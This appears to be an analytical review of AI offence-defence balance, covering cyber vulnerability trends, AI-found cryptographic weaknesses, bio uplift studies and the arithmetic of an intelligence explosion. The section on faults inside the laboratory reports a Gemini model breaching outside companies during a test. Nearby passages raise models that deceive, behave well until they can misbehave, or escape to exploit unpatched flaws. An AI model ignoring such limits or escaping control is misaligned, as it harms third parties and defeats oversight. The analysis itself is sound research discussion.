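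The median time between the publication of a flaw and the first evidence that attackers had used it also fell, from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in early 2026. But the number of flaws attacked within a month of publication stayed roughly the same, at about 200.

Google's count is more worrying because it is rising faster than VulnCheck's. Google's researchers recorded 141 exploited vulnerabilities between January and August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, as Greig (2026) reported for The Record. That is about two thirds more per month. Google's list is much shorter than VulnCheck's, so the totals are not comparable. The researchers think attackers may be using AI mainly to study patches and published flaws rather than to discover new ones. In one case, an AI agent working for a security firm found a serious flaw in software made by BeyondTrust. One group of attackers was exploiting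 it within four days of the flaw's publication, and five more groups had joined within a week.

These figures measure ordinary cybercrime and espionage much better than they measure the risk of catastrophe. A flaw in a small website's plug-in counts as much as one that could shut down a power grid, and a third of the exploited flaws on VulnCheck's list for early 2026 were in software for managing websites. The share of exploited flaws could stay at 1.4% right up to a disastrous attack. The figures are good evidence that AI has not yet overwhelmed defenders in general, but little evidence of how well the most important systems would withstand a determined attacker with a much better model.

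### Finding flaws faster than fixing them

Defenders gain from AI only if someone fixes the flaws it finds. The best public record comes from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026 to let selected organisations use its Mythos model to look for flaws in critical software. Anthropic also uses its models to search open-source software, much of which volunteers maintain. According to its dashboard (Anthropic, 2026), the models had produced 37,966 possible flaws by 2 November. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009. Maintainers had received reports of 5,087, including some that no outside firm had checked, and had patched 629.

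VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports even fewer fixes. Anthropic's public ledger listed only 217 findings as fixed, 15 more than in early September, although the models had found nearly 12,000 more possible flaws since then. Depending on the count, maintainers had fixed between 4% and 12% of the flaws reported to them.

Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives totals of 1,596 flaws reported and 97 fixed, or 6%, as of mid-2026. By Anthropic's own count, the fixed share had doubled by November, but reports grew so fast that the number of unfixed flaws tripled, from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500.

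This backlog may exaggerate the problem because it covers only open-source software. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that it leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products. An organisation with paid engineers and control over its own code can evidently keep up. According to Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws*, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of the Firefox browser while testing Mythos, more than ten times as many as an earlier model had found in a previous version. Some reports also don't need a fix. VulnCheck notes that the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had published 34 reports from Anthropic's scanning service, of which they rejected 19 and rated six as minor.

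Still, others can discover an unfixed flaw even if its first finder keeps quiet. VulnCheck warned that the longer a finding waits, the more likely someone else is to discover the same flaw. More than 1,600 of Anthropic's findings were duplicates, up from two in September. The other finders seem to have been on the defenders' side, but attackers can search the same code.

The slow steps are the ones people still do. Anthropic says its main limit is the number of human experts who can check findings, and maintainers then have to write and release a patch. AI could take over more of this work, but early results were poor. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two leading models to fix six serious and complicated flaws under varied conditions. They counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known route of attack and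 left the program's other behaviour intact. Few patches met this standard. Many closed only some of the routes, or passed the tests without removing the underlying cause. The work began in May 2026, so newer models may do better, and the result does not apply to simple bugs because the researchers chose hard cases.

Even a perfect patch protects only those who install it. Here slow diffusion counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. A hospital that takes years to adopt a new tool may also be slow to replace old equipment and update its software. An attacker can avoid the organisational delays that often slow the defender. Garrity notes that American federal guidance now recommends patching the most urgent flaws within three days. That is a demanding target for an organisation with few technical staff.

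### A weakness in the mathematics

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Cryptography keeps messages secret and lets a computer verify who it is communicating with. Most of the flaws described above are mistakes in particular programs, but these weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics. An ordinary patch cannot fix them, so everyone who uses the affected methods has to replace them.

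Both companies made their discoveries while testing unreleased models, so the discoveries did not depend on AI first spreading through the economy. A thief or a disloyal employee with access to such a model might have made the same discovery. The companies reported the weaknesses to the American government, restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods. They wrote that there was no immediate threat to the public. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported for The Record that American agencies had said three days earlier that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat", but that the National Security Agency had urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to newer methods. Because the companies have not named the affected systems, outsiders cannot judge how close anyone is to a practical attack.

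Encouragingly for defenders, the replacement already existed. Cryptographers had developed "post-quantum" standards in case someone built a quantum computer powerful enough to break current methods. These standards use different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses that the AI companies found. Kapoor and Narayanan recommend this kind of resilience, which helps wherever the threat comes from. The standards existed only because people had prepared for a danger that nobody had yet demonstrated, which supports Scott Alexander's case for early work on speculative risks.

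The remaining problem is how quickly organisations can switch to the new standards. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to move their own systems over several years, and now intend to finish in the first half of 2027. If two rich technology companies that know the details need months, other organisations will probably need longer. And if the weaknesses allow someone to decrypt messages, switching will not protect old messages that an attacker has already recorded. The two companies also warned that laboratories outside the United States are doing such research. Two teams reached similar results independently, which makes it more likely that a third could.

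### Biological weapons

A software company can patch millions of machines overnight, but vaccines and treatments take time to develop, make and distribute. However, a biological attacker faces physical obstacles that a hacker does not. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that AI may make information easier to obtain, but an attacker must also acquire materials, get access to specialised equipment and apply practical skills that people usually learn by doing.

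Their proposed defences therefore target the steps someone takes after consulting a model. Companies that make synthetic DNA can screen orders more carefully, governments can track access to dangerous materials, and trusted experts can probe these safeguards for gaps. These measures would also help against an attacker who never used AI. But they depend on wide coverage, because an attacker will look for a supplier that does not screen orders.

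Researchers use uplift studies to estimate how far AI weakens the obstacles. These studies typically compare people who have access to an AI model with similar people who have only ordinary resources such as the internet. If participants write a plan or answer questions, the study mostly measures access to information, which Kapoor and Narayanan already expect AI to improve. A stronger challenge to their argument could come from studies in which novices do harmless practical work in a laboratory. If novices with AI did much better than those without it, that would suggest a model can partly make up for the lack of know-how that now holds attackers back.

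Neither kind of study measures the whole offence-defence balance. A large effect on novices would matter less if suppliers reliably refused suspicious orders, and a small average effect would not rule out a large benefit to a few talented people. A careful trial also takes months, so the model it tested may be out of date by the time the researchers publish. The most useful evidence for the ranking would combine tests of what attackers can do with tests of whether screening stops them.

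### Faults inside the laboratory

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about misalignment rests partly on how organisations adopt technology. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that a system has to behave well in less important settings before anyone trusts it with more. If a robot stole paperclips, they say, its owner would shut it down and redesign it. They also discuss a game-playing agent that was supposed to win a boat race but learned to circle one area and hit the same targets for points. They think an agent with such a crude goal would be more useless than dangerous in the real world.

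An AI agent that is good at hacking may be able to do serious damage before anyone gives it an important job, contrary to what this argument assumes. In September 2026, The Record reported Google's statement that its Gemini model had breached three companies during a security test. The harm reached outside companies while Google was still finding out what the model could do. Those companies did not have to adopt Gemini or trust it with any decision to be exposed.

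Whether such a breach is misalignment depends on what the testers intended. If they told a model to attack a system and mistakenly connected it to a real one, the breach is an accident in Narayanan and Kapoor's terms. If the model had evidence that a target was off limits and attacked it anyway, it acted against its developer's intent. Isolating tests better would prevent the accident, but a model that ignores limits may do so again in another setting.

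Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly point out that the breach came to light and was far from a catastrophe. A developer that learns from it can isolate its tests and retrain the model before anyone gives it more responsibility, which is how they expect safety to improve. But their view also assumes that failures in early settings do little harm. That is true of a robot that steals a box of paperclips from a shop. In a test of hacking ability, the ability being tested is what makes a mistake harmful, so failed tests will do more harm as models improve. The incident therefore supports the prediction that faults show up early, but weakens the assumption that early faults do little harm.

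It also has little bearing on deception. Bad behaviour during a test reveals a model's fault, but the most worrying kind of system would behave well until it had a real opportunity to misbehave. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deceptive behaviour, and they would rely on defences outside the model to limit the damage if developers failed to detect it.

Those outside defences include secure software and well-protected infrastructure, which should work against misaligned AI as well as human attackers, so one investment reduces both risks. But if patches are in short supply, an AI system that escaped from its developer could use the same unpatched flaws as a criminal.

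### Defences outside the model

Another reason Narayanan and Kapoor concentrate on defences outside the model is that the model often lacks the context to recognise misuse. Someone preparing a fraudulent email might ask it to summarise a person's public profile and then to write a friendly message. Either request could be innocent, and only the person combining them knows the purpose. A model that refused all such requests would be useless to honest people. Email filters, secure browsers and staff training can stop the fraud whether a person or an AI wrote the message.

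Restrictions can also deprive defenders of tools they need. In the 1990s the American government limited exports of encryption software, arguing that it would help criminals. It later relaxed those rules, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Similarly, a model that refused to look for software flaws could not have helped Mozilla fix Firefox, while determined attackers could train their own.

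The reasoning is strongest for attacks that consist of many ordinary steps and can be interrupted along the way, and weaker for attacks that depend mostly on one rare ability. With the cryptographic weaknesses, controlling access gave people time to replace the vulnerable methods, and both companies are now adding safeguards to stop their models from helping with new attacks of this kind. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that limiting access may help in the short run, and that tests before release could give defenders time to prepare, but they object to relying on such limits as the main defence.

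Resilience, however, depends on many people acting. Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to pass laws, fund defences, build early-warning systems and help schools and hospitals protect themselves. They call the American government's record on this underwhelming, and blame accumulated procedures and too many opportunities to block decisions. They warn that policymakers who do not invest heavily in resilience may be forced into extraordinary measures that cost more and work less well.

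That warning means the ranking holds only if people work against catastrophic risks. A better model can find flaws in a browser for its maker as well as for a thief, so fast progress in AI does not by itself overturn the ranking. The ranking may no longer hold when new abilities reach attackers in months while patches, new cryptography or screening take years to reach the places that need them. This could happen even if AI spread through the rest of the economy as slowly as electricity did.

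## Would automated AI research bring a fast takeoff?

Defenders would have less time to patch software or screen DNA orders if AI took over the research that produces new AI abilities. How much less depends on whether each improvement in AI makes the next one come sooner.

An AI company can make its models more capable by using more computing power, which requires chips. It can also improve its software, meaning the algorithms, training methods and data that determine how much ability a given amount of computing power buys. Chip factories take years to build, whereas a company can use a better algorithm soon after finding it, so a feedback loop could run fastest in software. Suppose AI can do everything that the company's researchers do. The loop then has four steps:

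1. Thousands of copies of the company's best model work as researchers. They propose ideas, write code, run experiments and interpret the results.
2. They find a better algorithm.
3. With that algorithm, the same chips can run more copies, or the company can train a more capable model to replace them.
4. The larger or more capable workforce gets more research done each month and looks for the next algorithm.

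Diminishing returns work against this loop. Researchers find the easy ideas first, so each further improvement takes more work than the last. Progress accelerates if the workforce grows faster than the work gets harder, and otherwise slows down even though machines do all the research. The mathematician I. J. Good called the accelerating case an "intelligence explosion" in 1965.

### The arithmetic of the loop

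Researchers at Forethought and elsewhere summarise the contest in one number, r, which is how many times software quality doubles each time the total research done to date doubles.

If r is 2, one doubling of total research gives two doublings of software. To double software once, total research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/2), or about 1.41. In general, the factor is 2^(1/r), so each software doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before. But once AI does the research, each software doubling also doubles the speed of the researchers. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the one before.

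With r = 2, each doubling needs 1.41 times as much research as the last, but the workforce is twice as fast, so the doubling takes about 0.71 times as long and progress accelerates. With r = 0.5, each doubling needs four times as much research and takes twice as long, so progress keeps slowing. The dividing line is r = 1, where every doubling takes the same time.

The table shows what follows if the first doubling after full automation takes two months, a figure chosen only for illustration. Ten doublings make software about a thousand times better.

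| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for five doublings | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 5 years | 171 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 times | 15 months | 4 years |
| 1 | The same | 10 months | 20 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 8 months | 13 months |
| 2 | 0.71 times | 6 months | 7 months |

Taken literally, r = 2 implies an unlimited number of doublings in the first seven months. That is impossible because there must be some limit to how good an algorithm can be, and r has to fall as researchers approach it. The row for r = 0.8 shows why it is risky to rely too much on the dividing line. Progress there slows continually, yet software still becomes a thousand times better in four years because progress starts so fast.

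### Estimates of r

In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) reviewed evidence on how much past research effort had improved AI algorithms. They concluded that the feedback from automating AI research could overcome diminishing returns and accelerate progress even without additional chips.

Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden then estimated the size of the jump in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They used values of r from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. They thought it about 60% likely that full automation would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about 20% likely that it would compress more than ten years into less than one.

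These percentages also depend on how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. Davidson asked various people how efficiency might rise beyond that of the human brain and by how much, then had others review the results, so the 20% estimate is a structured guess. In comments on the paper, he accepted that the true uncertainty is much wider than the modelled range, which would make a very dramatic jump more likely than the paper implies.

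Nobody observes r directly, so it is hard to estimate. A common method is to divide the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* estimates that developers need about six times less computing power each year to reach the same capability, which means efficiency doubles about 2.6 times a year. If research inputs doubled twice a year, r would be 1.3 and the loop would accelerate, but if they doubled three times a year, r would be about 0.9 and the loop would fade. Outsiders don't know the inputs nearly well enough to determine which case applies.

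The efficiency figure may also be too high for this purpose. Some algorithms work much better in large training runs than in small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a technique that multiplies efficiency by 1.1 in small runs but by 4 in runs 100,000 times larger. Companies have made their training runs larger every year, so part of the measured gains from new algorithms comes from the extra chips. In a software-only loop, training runs would stay roughly the same size and that part would mostly disappear.

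Davidson thinks the correction is small because he guesses that companies measure algorithmic progress every few months, which leaves training runs little time to grow between measurements. His example uses a longer gap of one year. Suppose a company trains its 2026 model with three times as much computing power as its 2025 model, and the old algorithms would have needed ten times the 2025 amount to match the new model. The apparent gain in efficiency is 3.3 times. If the company instead tries the new algorithms at the 2025 scale, the gain might be 2.5 times. Davidson also invented these numbers, but they would lower r by about a quarter, enough to take an estimate of 1.2 below 1. The correction should be smaller when companies measure every few months, but even a small one matters because the best estimates are so close to 1. Davidson wants AI companies to publish the measurements that would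 settle the question.

### Experiments need chips

Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and an automated workforce would share the same chips. The simple model's assumption that twice as many researchers do twice as much research therefore fails if the supply of chips doesn't grow too.

How much this matters depends on how well thinking can substitute for experiments. Suppose doubling either labour or computing power alone multiplies research output by about 1.41. A workforce that becomes twice as fast on the same chips then gets only 1.41 times as much done. At r = 2, each software doubling also needs 1.41 times as much research as the one before, so progress continues at a steady rate. It accelerates only if r is above 2, rather than above 1. If labour and computing power substitute for each other less well than this, extra researchers eventually achieve almost nothing.

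In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure whether research labour can substitute for computing power. They fitted two versions of an economic model to data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In the basic version, the two were substitutes, which leaves an intelligence explosion possible. In the other, which accounted for the growing size of the leading models, they were complements, meaning that a shortage of one limits the value of the other. The versions rest on different assumptions about experiments. In the basic version, a better algorithm reduces the computing power a small experiment needs, so a company can run more experiments on the same chips. The other version assumes that researchers can trust only experiments near full size, which need more computing power as models grow.

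Eth and Davidson thought there were possible ways around both this bottleneck and the months it takes to train a new model from scratch. Automated researchers might learn more from small experiments, for instance, or improve an existing model without retraining it. It is unknown whether these methods would be good enough. Even the AI 2027 team, which expects an explosion, found that allowing for training time made its modelled takeoff somewhat slower.

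### How much of the research AI does now

All of this concerns what would happen after AI had taken over the research. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*).

Anthropic used a scale from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. The scale, which resembles the one for self-driving cars, runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human involvement. In between, AI first assists people and then collaborates with them. At AL4, which Anthropic calls leading, AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction while people only supervise. By August, more than 90% of the work had reached at least the collaboration level, but none had reached AL5.

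The Chinese technology site IT之家 described the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic collected about 15,000 model-development tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026, and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them in the most detailed tier. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the levels.

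This method can show that a large change has happened, because a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is too big to be explained by a few doubtful ratings. The rise also fits the company's other reports of how it works. The exact percentage is less reliable, because the rater and the subject are the same model. If Claude tends to overrate its own part in the work, a second copy will probably make the same mistake. The records also over-represent tasks that somebody wrote down. Two researchers' decision to abandon a project may matter more than a hundred scripts, but a conversation like that is much less likely to appear in the sample.

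Research speed also doesn't rise in proportion to the share of tasks automated. In a simple model, research consists of 100 equally long tasks done one after another, and AI does some of them instantly while the rest take as long as before. Research would go only about 1.35 times as fast with 26 tasks automated, 10 times as fast with 90, and 100 times as fast with 99. Most of the acceleration comes with the last few tasks, so a company could automate most of its research and see only a modest change, then a very large one as it automated the rest.

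Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes two companion measures, which track how well the company oversees its AI agents and how it divides its computing power. Earlier in the year, researchers at GovAI, an AI governance research centre, had proposed several metrics for automated research, and Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion* (2026) urged governments to support such efforts. To estimate r, outsiders would need data on research inputs and the resulting efficiency gains, which none of Anthropic's three measures provides.

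### Has research sped up?

The best evidence on this comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests advanced AI models. Its staff spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, examined internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

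Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but found that AI could not yet make very significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training.

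Readers cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic said publicly in August that AI had not yet sped up its research by a factor of two. In the private version of the same report, which it gave to METR, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and it considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

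Doubling the pace of progress requires much more than doubling the pace of researchers, according to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Her reasoning runs as follows:

- Capability depends on training compute as well as algorithms. If each had supplied half of the old growth, and training compute keeps growing at the old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra allows for two to three times.
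- Better algorithms in turn require both labour and experiments. If the two are equally important, labour has to speed up by the square of that number, or four to nine times.
- Good ideas also run out faster when researchers use them up faster. Holding the new pace for several months therefore takes still more, perhaps ten times the old labour.

Anthropic's staff informally reported a speedup of about 12 times, close to Cotra's result. But her calculation depends heavily on its starting point. If it started from METR's estimate of 1.4 for all developers instead of a doubling, and kept the same equal split, algorithms would be improving 1.8 times as fast and labour would have sped up only about threefold. Cotra says her figure is very uncertain.

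In the third step of Cotra's reasoning, progress would gradually slow if the speedup of researchers stayed at ten times, because ideas would keep getting harder to find. Progress would keep its pace or accelerate only if AI kept taking over more of the work. Cotra expects that this may happen very quickly. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in the coming year.

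A pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong offers a less dramatic explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before they answer. Nobody attributed that change to AI research assistants, which were not good enough at the time. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025. Each company's progress therefore sped up once, by about the same factor, and Anthropic may just have benefited later from large-scale reasoning training.

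Epoch AI's figures support the first half of this account. Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in the leading models' progress to April 2024, roughly when reasoning models began to appear. In its *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, three of four measures showed faster progress, and trends for reasoning models were two to three times as steep as for others. METR also acknowledges that causes other than AI probably mattered in late 2025. Its reasons for attributing most of the present acceleration to AI are redacted, so the public evidence does not yet show which explanation is right. Future scores could settle this, because a single change of training method would leave Anthropic's progress steady at its new rate, while a research loop should speed it up again.

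### Kaplan on algorithms and limits

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. This matters because a loop confined to software would have little effect if most progress came from bigger computers. Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high.

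If outsiders have also overestimated how fast training compute was growing, they have credited chips with gains that came from software, and their estimates of r are too low. But Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A company can train a leading model on a moderate number of chips after using many more on experiments to learn how. His account therefore supports the view that software drives progress, but it doesn't answer the objection that the experiments need compute.

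Kaplan was replying to a proposal from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, for slowing the loop down. AI companies would agree on a series of limits, defined partly in terms of pretraining loss, and cross each one only once they could better understand and monitor their models. Pretraining loss measures how well a model compresses text after the first stage of training, and a lower loss means a stronger model. Kaplan shared Anthropic's figures and wants to avoid recursive self-improvement (RSI) without human oversight, but he sees drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Pretraining loss doesn't reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, which comes later and gives reasoning models much of their ability, so a company could stay within the limit while its models improved rapidly.

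### Delegation and explosion

Narayanan responded to Anthropic's 26% figure within days, in a note on the Substack account aisnakeoil. He welcomed the company's openness but thought people were reading far too much into the chart. He argued that delegating tasks, automating tasks, automating a process, making faster progress, recursive self-improvement and an intelligence explosion are six different things, and that none guarantees the next.

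A researcher who asks an AI to write a test script has delegated the task, but she has automated it only when she no longer needs to check the script. The research process is automated when such tasks run together without her, and this speeds up progress only if it produces better models. Even recursive self-improvement would be an explosion only if each round took less time than the one before, which requires a high enough r, as defined above.

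Narayanan's main evidence is software engineering. At many companies, AI can now write nearly all the code, but they still need engineers, who release software moderately faster. A year earlier, many people had hoped or feared that output would explode and engineers would become obsolete at this point. It remains unclear whether users are better off, and problems with code quality, maintenance and burnout are emerging. Narayanan thinks people should expect the same by default as the share of research led by AI approaches 100%.

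He adds a problem specific to research. Individual scientists have become more productive, while science as a whole has slowed down by most measures. A laboratory can count papers and experiments as they appear, but it often learns only years later which ones mattered, so it tends to maximise their number rather than their importance. AI may make this worse, because researchers who use the same few models will tend to have similar ideas.

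Software engineering is a reasonable precedent for the early links in this chain, but AI research differs in two ways that make a feedback loop more likely. AI developers can measure many of their goals automatically, whereas users' satisfaction with an app is hard to measure. They can also use each better model to help build its successor, which app developers can't do with an app. METR's findings, published about six weeks after the note, suggest that automation has already sped up progress at one company, at least on benchmarks. They do not show that progress on harder-to-measure work has sped up as much.

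Narayanan's prediction about the work left to people is more important for takeoff. He expects AI to take over any task that people understand well enough to specify, while people keep the "interstitial" work between tasks, which is essential but hard to formalise. If so, progress could go no faster than people can do that work. He welcomes this limit because it leaves points where people can exercise oversight, but says that full recursive self-improvement could upset this balance.

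The effect of this bottleneck depends on its size. If interstitial work took up 5% of researchers' time and they could do it no faster than now, research could still go up to 20 times as fast. The human share would have to be both large and permanent to rule out a fast takeoff, and a company in a race would have a strong incentive to shrink it. His argument that external bottlenecks would prevent superintelligence even after full automation avoids this weakness, but it applies better to medicine or politics than to writing algorithms.

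### Two cases against a takeoff

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Ramez Naam (2026) estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger than current data suggest just to sustain itself, let alone run away. He expects AI to progress faster than nearly any other technology. But keeping up that pace has required exponentially more resources, and large gains on benchmarks have brought much smaller gains in real research. Better AI may therefore be needed just to prevent a slowdown. He also wrote in September 2026 that there was no sign of acceleration.

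METR's report is the best answer to that last point. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) explains why Naam could have missed it. Someone looking only at released models could see steady progress with one jump when Mythos arrived, but Anthropic's unreleased models show a steeper trend. Even well-informed people had expected a smaller speedup. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had predicted only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

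Naam's argument about diminishing returns holds up better against this evidence. Cotra also assumes that ideas get harder to find, and even with a doubled pace, the loop could still fade once AI has taken over the work it can do. They disagree about whether AI's share of the work will grow fast enough to outweigh the increasing difficulty, and estimates of r fall on both sides of 1, which leaves the question open. Naam acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he may be doing the same.

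If the software loop fades, a takeoff would be slower but still possible, because other loops could follow. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three types of intelligence explosion*, describe one in which AI also designs better chips and another in which it automates the whole chain of production, including chip factories. These loops would start more gradually, because factories and machines take time to build, but they could eventually become very fast and would not be limited by a fixed supply of computing power.

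In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) doubts that rapid progress will lead to general superintelligence. He says researchers at leading companies are impressed by how good AI has become at engineering, and he agrees that models will be superhuman at programming large clusters of chips within a few years. He thinks AI may also automate much of the research on model architecture and training data in two or three years. Computers can easily verify this sort of work, for example by measuring how fast a training run goes. He expects the resulting models to be much cheaper but not dramatically different in nature, perhaps without valuable superhuman abilities outside mathematics and coding. He also expects most of the easy efficiency gains to run out in a few years.

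But making models cheaper is hard to separate from making them more capable. If algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the recent gains in capability, as Kaplan reports, then efficiency is much of what has made models better. Lambert expects engineering to stop being the main obstacle to testing ideas, and an automated laboratory could test many more of them, including ideas for new kinds of model. His strongest point is about abilities that computers cannot easily check, such as judgement in business or politics. A feedback loop that improved AI research but not this judgement would produce a narrower system than "takeoff" usually implies. Neither METR's benchmarks nor Anthropic's index of tasks can rule out that outcome.

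### Faster progress or a takeoff

In a fast takeoff, AI goes far beyond human level within a few years at most, so doubling the speed of progress is not enough by itself. If the change would otherwise take 30 years, it would still take 15 at twice the speed. At ten times the speed it would take three, which is a fast takeoff even if progress never accelerates again. A brief explosion in progress would not be a fast takeoff if it ended when AI was only slightly better than the best human researchers.

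METR's result so far shows faster progress, as does a rise from 26% to 90% in the share of research that Claude leads, if Anthropic's models keep improving at the present rate. The evidence of a takeoff would be much stronger if successive gains of the same size took less and less time on a roughly constant supply of chips, and if they extended to work that can't be scored by a benchmark.

A fast takeoff could happen inside a few companies before it changed much outside them, with hospitals and parliaments still working at their old speed. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that Anthropic expects only compute to limit the pace of progress if AI designs its own successors. But according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the company also accepts that even such a system could not learn what a drug does over decades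 of use or bring forward an election.

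## How soon is transformative AI expected, and how fast is AI spreading?

On the normal technology view, strong AGI is far off or will arrive gradually, and existing AI will spread slowly. Either forecast could be wrong while the other is right. AI could match the best human experts in 2028 while most hospitals still run software from 2015, or it could stop improving tomorrow and still take over much office work by 2040.

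### Different events under one name

Published forecasts of "AGI" differ by decades, partly because forecasters are predicting different events. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists six possible endpoints for a timeline, including the development of a system with particular abilities, its first effects on the physical world, the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome, and an open AI takeover. These events could be years apart.

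The AI 2027 team uses three milestones:

- **Automated Coder:** a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.
- **Superhuman AI Researcher:** a company would rather dismiss its human researchers and rely on AI than employ the world's best researchers without any AI.
- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI:** AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This is the closest of the three to strong AGI.

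An AI company could pass the first two milestones while the rest of the economy hardly changed, because both describe what the company itself would choose.

### The AI 2027 team's changing dates

Three of the people who wrote the scenario have published their median dates for strong AGI, meaning the year by which each thinks it is as likely as not to have arrived.

| Forecaster | Median in April 2025 | Median in November 2025 |
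|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 2028 | 2030 |
| Eli Lifland | 2031 | 2035 |
| Thomas Larsen | 2031 | 2033 |

They attributed the later dates to events since publication and improvements in their forecasting model in a joint essay with Narayanan and Kapoor in Asterisk. In 2026 they moved back towards earlier dates. Their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for Top-Expert-Dominating AI became about a year and a half earlier. In August Kokotajlo, who expects the fastest progress of the group, gave a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher arriving before 2029.

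On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027. They gave Top-Expert-Dominating AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much, so a pause agreed by governments or companies would not prove them wrong.

The main cause of the revision was METR's report on Anthropic, which Lifland and colleagues take to mean that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. METR measured a pace 1.9 times the old one and credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration, or roughly 0.7 of the extra 0.9. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model implied less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. Until then, AI's contribution to AI research had lagged further behind the AI 2027 scenario than their other measures had.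 If METR is right, that contribution is now about five months ahead of the scenario.

To turn the speedup into a date, they extended several trends:

- "Research taste", the judgement to choose promising experiments, would reach the required level between July and the end of 2027 if it kept improving at its recent rate.
- The share of Anthropic's research that AI carries out would reach it in late 2027.
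- Employees' own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work would reach it in mid-2028.
- The group's full model gives February 2027 if it keeps only those simulated histories that match a 1.7-fold speedup, and a later date if the histories must also match a smaller speedup in May.

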